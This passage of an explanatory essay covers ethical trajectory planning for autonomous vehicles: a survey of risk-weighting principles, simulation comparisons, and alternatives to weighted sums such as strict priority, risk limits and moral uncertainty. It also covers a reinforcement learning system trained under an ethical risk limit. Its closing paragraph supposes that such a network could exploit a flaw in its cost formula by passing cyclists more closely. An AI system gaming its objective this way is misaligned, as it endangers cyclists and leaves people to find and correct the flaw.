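Geisslinger put the question to the public in an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. Each of its nine questions offers two options, and each option gives two anonymous people a probability of harm and a severity between 0 and 1. In one question, the first option gives one person an 80% chance of harm of severity 0.6 and leaves the other safe. The second option gives the first person a 70% chance of harm of severity 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of harm of severity 1.0. Total risk is 0.48 either way, so the answer depends on whether the participant gives more weight to equality or to avoiding the worst harm. Unlike the Moral Machine, the survey covers probabilities and degrees of injury and leaves out personal features.

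Each answer rules out some combinations of the three weights, which must add up to 1. After nine answers, the method takes the centre of the remaining region as the participant's weights. If no combination fits every answer, it picks the one that violates the answers least.

Geisslinger removed participants who had answered any question in under two seconds, leaving 247 of 273. On average, they gave total risk a weight of 53.5%, worst harm 34.7% and equality 11.7%. The formula could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of them, compared with about 7% of people who answered at random. This is good evidence that the three principles describe the participants' choices, but the participants were not typical of the public. Most were men who had found the survey through LinkedIn or a journal article, and many of these men were German and in their twenties. Participants also disagreed widely, with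 weights for worst harm spanning about 85 percentage points.

With these average weights, w_E is 0.22 of w_B, so the car in the running example stays in its lane. The margin is narrow. Without the worst-harm term, the weighted total is 0.0334 for staying and 0.0348 for swerving. Geisslinger and colleagues had used equal weights in their 2022 simulations, and the car would have swerved with those. The survey had no question about fault, so the discount of 0.5 is still an assumption. With a discount of 0.45, the car would swerve even with the survey's weights.

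### What the principles changed in simulation

Geisslinger then ran six versions of the planner, all without the fault discount, through 2,000 simulated scenarios. The ethical version uses the survey's average weights, and three others use a single principle each. The selfish version counts only risk to the car's occupants, and the baseline ignores risk. The figures are the total severity of all simulated crashes.

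| Version | Car's occupants | Everyone else | Pedestrians, cyclists and similar (part of everyone else) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

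Most of the improvement came from counting collision risk at all. Even the selfish version nearly halved total harm, because a car that avoids crashes to protect its passengers usually protects other people too. The ethical version reduced the total by only another 0.33, and a single crash of that severity would account for the difference.

The principles had more effect on who was hurt. Compared with the selfish version, the ethical one more than halved harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people, from 3.41 to 1.50. Harm to the autonomous car's occupants rose by 0.51, and harm to people in other vehicles rose from 3.16 to 4.23. Many people would approve of shifting harm towards those protected by a vehicle, but more of the added harm fell on people in other vehicles than on the autonomous car's own occupants.

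Minimising only the worst harm did hardly better than ignoring risk. A planner that disregards probability will choose a likely crash over a slightly worse one that is very unlikely. Minimising total risk alone gave nearly the same results as the ethical combination, so the survey's weights on equality and worst harm made little visible difference in these scenarios. Geisslinger also reports that the selfish and ethical cars took almost the same path in any one scenario, and that differences appeared only across many scenarios.

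The scenarios come from CommonRoad, which includes many that its designers made deliberately hard, and the other road users never react to the car. When Wei and Wang reran the original planner, it completed only 70.7% of the scenarios. The totals are therefore useful for comparing the versions, but not for predicting harm on real roads.

The cost function also counts deviations from the route and from the target speed, so all these results depend on the weight on J_risk, which determines how much danger the car accepts to keep up its speed. Geisslinger set this weight by trial and error for a basic planner and kept it fixed. The survey did not ask about it, even though it matters on every journey and w_E matters mainly when principles conflict.

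### Alternatives to a weighted sum

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one principle can outweigh any loss on another. Designers who want to prevent this can rank the considerations strictly and use each one only to break ties on those above it. According to Li and Okhrin, a 2020 planner by Wang and colleagues ranks road users by priority and reduces the collision risk to each in that order. Strict priority works well when a car can avoid a child by scraping a parked van. If injury to people ranks above damage to property, the planner will scrape the van whatever the repair costs, and nobody has to put a price on the injury.

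Strict priority works badly when a tiny difference in the top-ranked consideration decides the choice. Suppose pedestrians rank above passengers. One trajectory gives a pedestrian a risk of 0.010 and the passengers a risk of 0.001, while another gives the pedestrian 0.009 and the passengers 0.300. Strict priority selects the second because its risk to the pedestrian is slightly lower. Since estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, lower-ranked considerations would hardly ever affect the choice.

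Ignoring small differences helps, but it can make the preferences circular. Suppose the planner treats risks within 0.05 of each other as equal and then prefers the faster trajectory. If A has a risk of 0 and takes 30 seconds, B has 0.04 and takes 20, and C has 0.08 and takes 10, then the planner prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. It can avoid this by considering only trajectories whose risk is within 0.05 of the safest one's and choosing the fastest of them, which is B.

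A hard limit excludes any option above a certain risk, whatever its advantages. It suits a car stuck behind a cyclist when overtaking would be dangerous, because saving time then cannot justify the manoeuvre. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) makes a first attempt to derive such a limit by comparing autonomous vehicles with other means of transport, the way regulators weigh the risks and benefits of a drug. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, lower limits reduced risk.

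A limit on individual risk can lead to greater total harm when large groups are involved. Suppose no individual may face a risk above 0.10, and a car must expose either one person to a risk of 0.11 or twenty people to a risk of 0.08 each. The car has to choose the twenty, although total expected harm is then 1.60 instead of 0.11. A limit also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it, which is likely in the last second before a crash.

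A designer may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a 2017 chapter by Bhargava and Kim, *Autonomous vehicles and moral uncertainty*, on this problem. A common method assigns each theory a credence, meaning the probability that it is correct, and selects the option with the lowest expected wrongness:

expected wrongness = sum over theories of (credence × wrongness according to that theory)

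This is sensible when one theory gives a weak reason and another a strong one. Suppose a designer is 60% confident that only total harm matters, and 40% confident that it is seriously wrong to steer danger towards people who were safe. If swerving would reduce total harm only from 0.20 to 0.19, the car should stay in its lane, because following the more probable theory alone would risk a serious wrong for a trivial gain.

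The method fails when a theory contains an absolute prohibition. If the designer has even 1% credence in a theory that treats endangering a bystander as infinitely wrong, the expected wrongness of swerving is infinite. The car then could not expose one bystander to a tiny risk, even to save ten people from near-certain death.

Expected wrongness is itself a weighted sum, with credences as part of the weights. Someone must also decide how much wrongness under one theory equals one unit under another, and doubling the scale for equality has the same effect as doubling w_E. The planner could instead give each theory a vote weighted by its credence, which requires no common scale. But voting doesn't account for how much is at stake under each theory, so a path weakly favoured by a theory with 60% credence would always beat one strongly favoured by a theory with 40%.

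These methods give different answers in the running example, again with r = 0.5:

| Method | Setting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w_E below a quarter of w_B | Stay |
| Weighted sum | w_E above a quarter of w_B | Swerve |
| Strict priority | Discounted total risk first | Stay |
| Strict priority | Equality first | Swerve |
| Limit for each person | 0.10 | Swerve |
| Limit for each person | 0.05 | Neither course passes |
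| Vote of the principles | Survey's average weights as votes | Stay |

Designers who replace the weighted sum with a ranking, a limit or credences still make a moral decision when they choose the ranking, set the limit or assign the credences. The Munich planner already combines a strict ranking of validity levels, one of which enforces a limit, with a weighted sum that chooses among the remaining trajectories. This is reasonable for everyday driving, where the limit can exclude reckless manoeuvres, but in an unavoidable crash the weighted sum alone determines the choice.

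### Learning to drive under a risk limit

Li and Okhrin instead apply a limit during training. Their system, EthicAR, is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It outputs a target speed, a target sideways position and the time in which to reach them, rather than comparing candidate trajectories. Conventional software turns these targets into a smooth path and then into steering and acceleration.

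The network earns rewards for making progress and staying close to a desired speed, and loses some for jerky driving. Reaching the destination earns 25 points. Hitting another vehicle costs 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist costs 15, the same as leaving the road. Li and Okhrin keep the ethical cost separate from this reward. It uses the Munich formulas for total risk, inequality and worst harm, with equal weights and no fault discount. Training then looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that solves

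maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total ethical cost ≤ η

where η is the limit, and both totals give later events less weight. In practice, the training algorithm maximises

reward − λ × (ethical cost − η)

and adjusts λ as it goes. While the cost is above the limit, λ rises, so risky driving becomes more expensive. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero. λ does the same job as the weight on risk that Geisslinger set by hand, except that here the designer chooses the limit and training finds the weight.

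The limit applies to an average, which makes it much weaker than *R*max. If we ignore the lower weight on later events, a policy with no ethical cost on nine drives and a cost of 6 on the tenth averages 0.6. It would therefore satisfy a limit of 0.6, even though the first nine drives don't protect a passer-by on the tenth.

### Replaying rare dangers

Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the ethical cost is close to zero most of the time and the network has little opportunity to learn from it. Reinforcement learning systems often store past experiences and train on them repeatedly, usually picking them at random. Li and Okhrin pick more often those that the network predicted badly. The priority of an experience is

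priority = ω_r × (error in predicted reward) + ω_c × (error in predicted ethical cost)

The weights ω_r and ω_c add up to 1, and the larger error gets the larger weight, up to five sixths. For example, if a near miss produces a reward error of 1 and a cost error of 4, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the priority is 3.4. An uneventful moment with errors of 1 and 0.1 has a priority of 0.85, so if sampling is proportional to priority, the network trains on the near miss four times as often. A correction then reduces the influence of frequently sampled experiences on each update, because otherwise the network would train as if near misses were common.

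Li and Okhrin trained the system in simulation on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded in US cities, and tested it on 75 others. These are the average estimated risks in the tests, with a limit of 0.6 where one applies:

| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Ethical cost as a penalty in the reward, no limit | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Ethical limit, ordinary replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
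| Ethical limit, prioritised replay, no memory of earlier moments | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Full system, selfish limit | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Full system, ethical limit | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The limit alone was no better than a simple penalty. Risk to others fell well below the penalty's level only when Li and Okhrin combined the limit with prioritised replay and a memory of earlier moments. As in the Munich simulations, most of the reduction came from considering collision risk at all, since even the selfish version cut risk to others to 0.099. The further reduction to 0.071 is less certain, because the reported spread is ±0.074.

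Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting other people also makes the car itself safer. This was true with limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but with a limit of 1.0 the risk to the car was lower in the selfish version, at 0.025 against 0.031.

The behaviour in individual scenes is easier to judge. On a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, the version without an ethical cost tried to overtake a cyclist through a narrow gap, while the full system stayed behind. In another scene, another car turned onto the main road although the autonomous car had priority. The full system gave way, but the version without an ethical cost and the one with ordinary replay both crashed. A driver who insisted on the right of way might not have been at fault for the crash, so leaving fault out of the cost arguably produced better driving.

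Li and Okhrin calculated risk from the recorded paths of pedestrians and cyclists, with noise added. This is a fair way to train the network, which does not see those paths when it acts. But a recorded pedestrian cannot hesitate or step back when the simulated car behaves differently from the traffic in the recording. The results are therefore little evidence of how the system would handle people who respond to it.

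### What learning adds to a hand-written cost

Li and Okhrin selected EthicAR's principles, weighted them equally and set the limits. Through training, the system learns how to satisfy that standard, but it gains no moral knowledge because the training uses no human judgements about crashes. A policy that learns from human feedback has its own problems, but its standard at least comes from the people who give the feedback.

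A network that learns from the accumulated cost of a drive may satisfy that standard better than a planner that looks only two seconds ahead. The Munich planner doesn't slow down for a conflict four seconds away, because none of its trajectories extends that far. The network can learn to slow down early and so avoid a choice between victims later. It also doesn't have to calculate the risk of every candidate trajectory while driving.

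The disadvantage is that nobody can see afterwards why EthicAR made a decision. The Munich planner can store the separate costs of each trajectory for investigators, while EthicAR records only a speed, a position and a time. EthicAR's inputs also include at most four pedestrians or cyclists, so it cannot distinguish a group of five from a group of twenty, even though the ethical cost is supposed to depend on total risk.

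A learning system may also exploit mistakes in the formula. Li and Okhrin's collision probability is zero unless the predicted outlines overlap, and severity does not depend on distance, so passing a cyclist at 10 cm is penalised no more than passing at the same speed with a metre to spare. A network rewarded for speed may therefore learn to pass closer, and a person would have to notice and correct the flaw in the formula.
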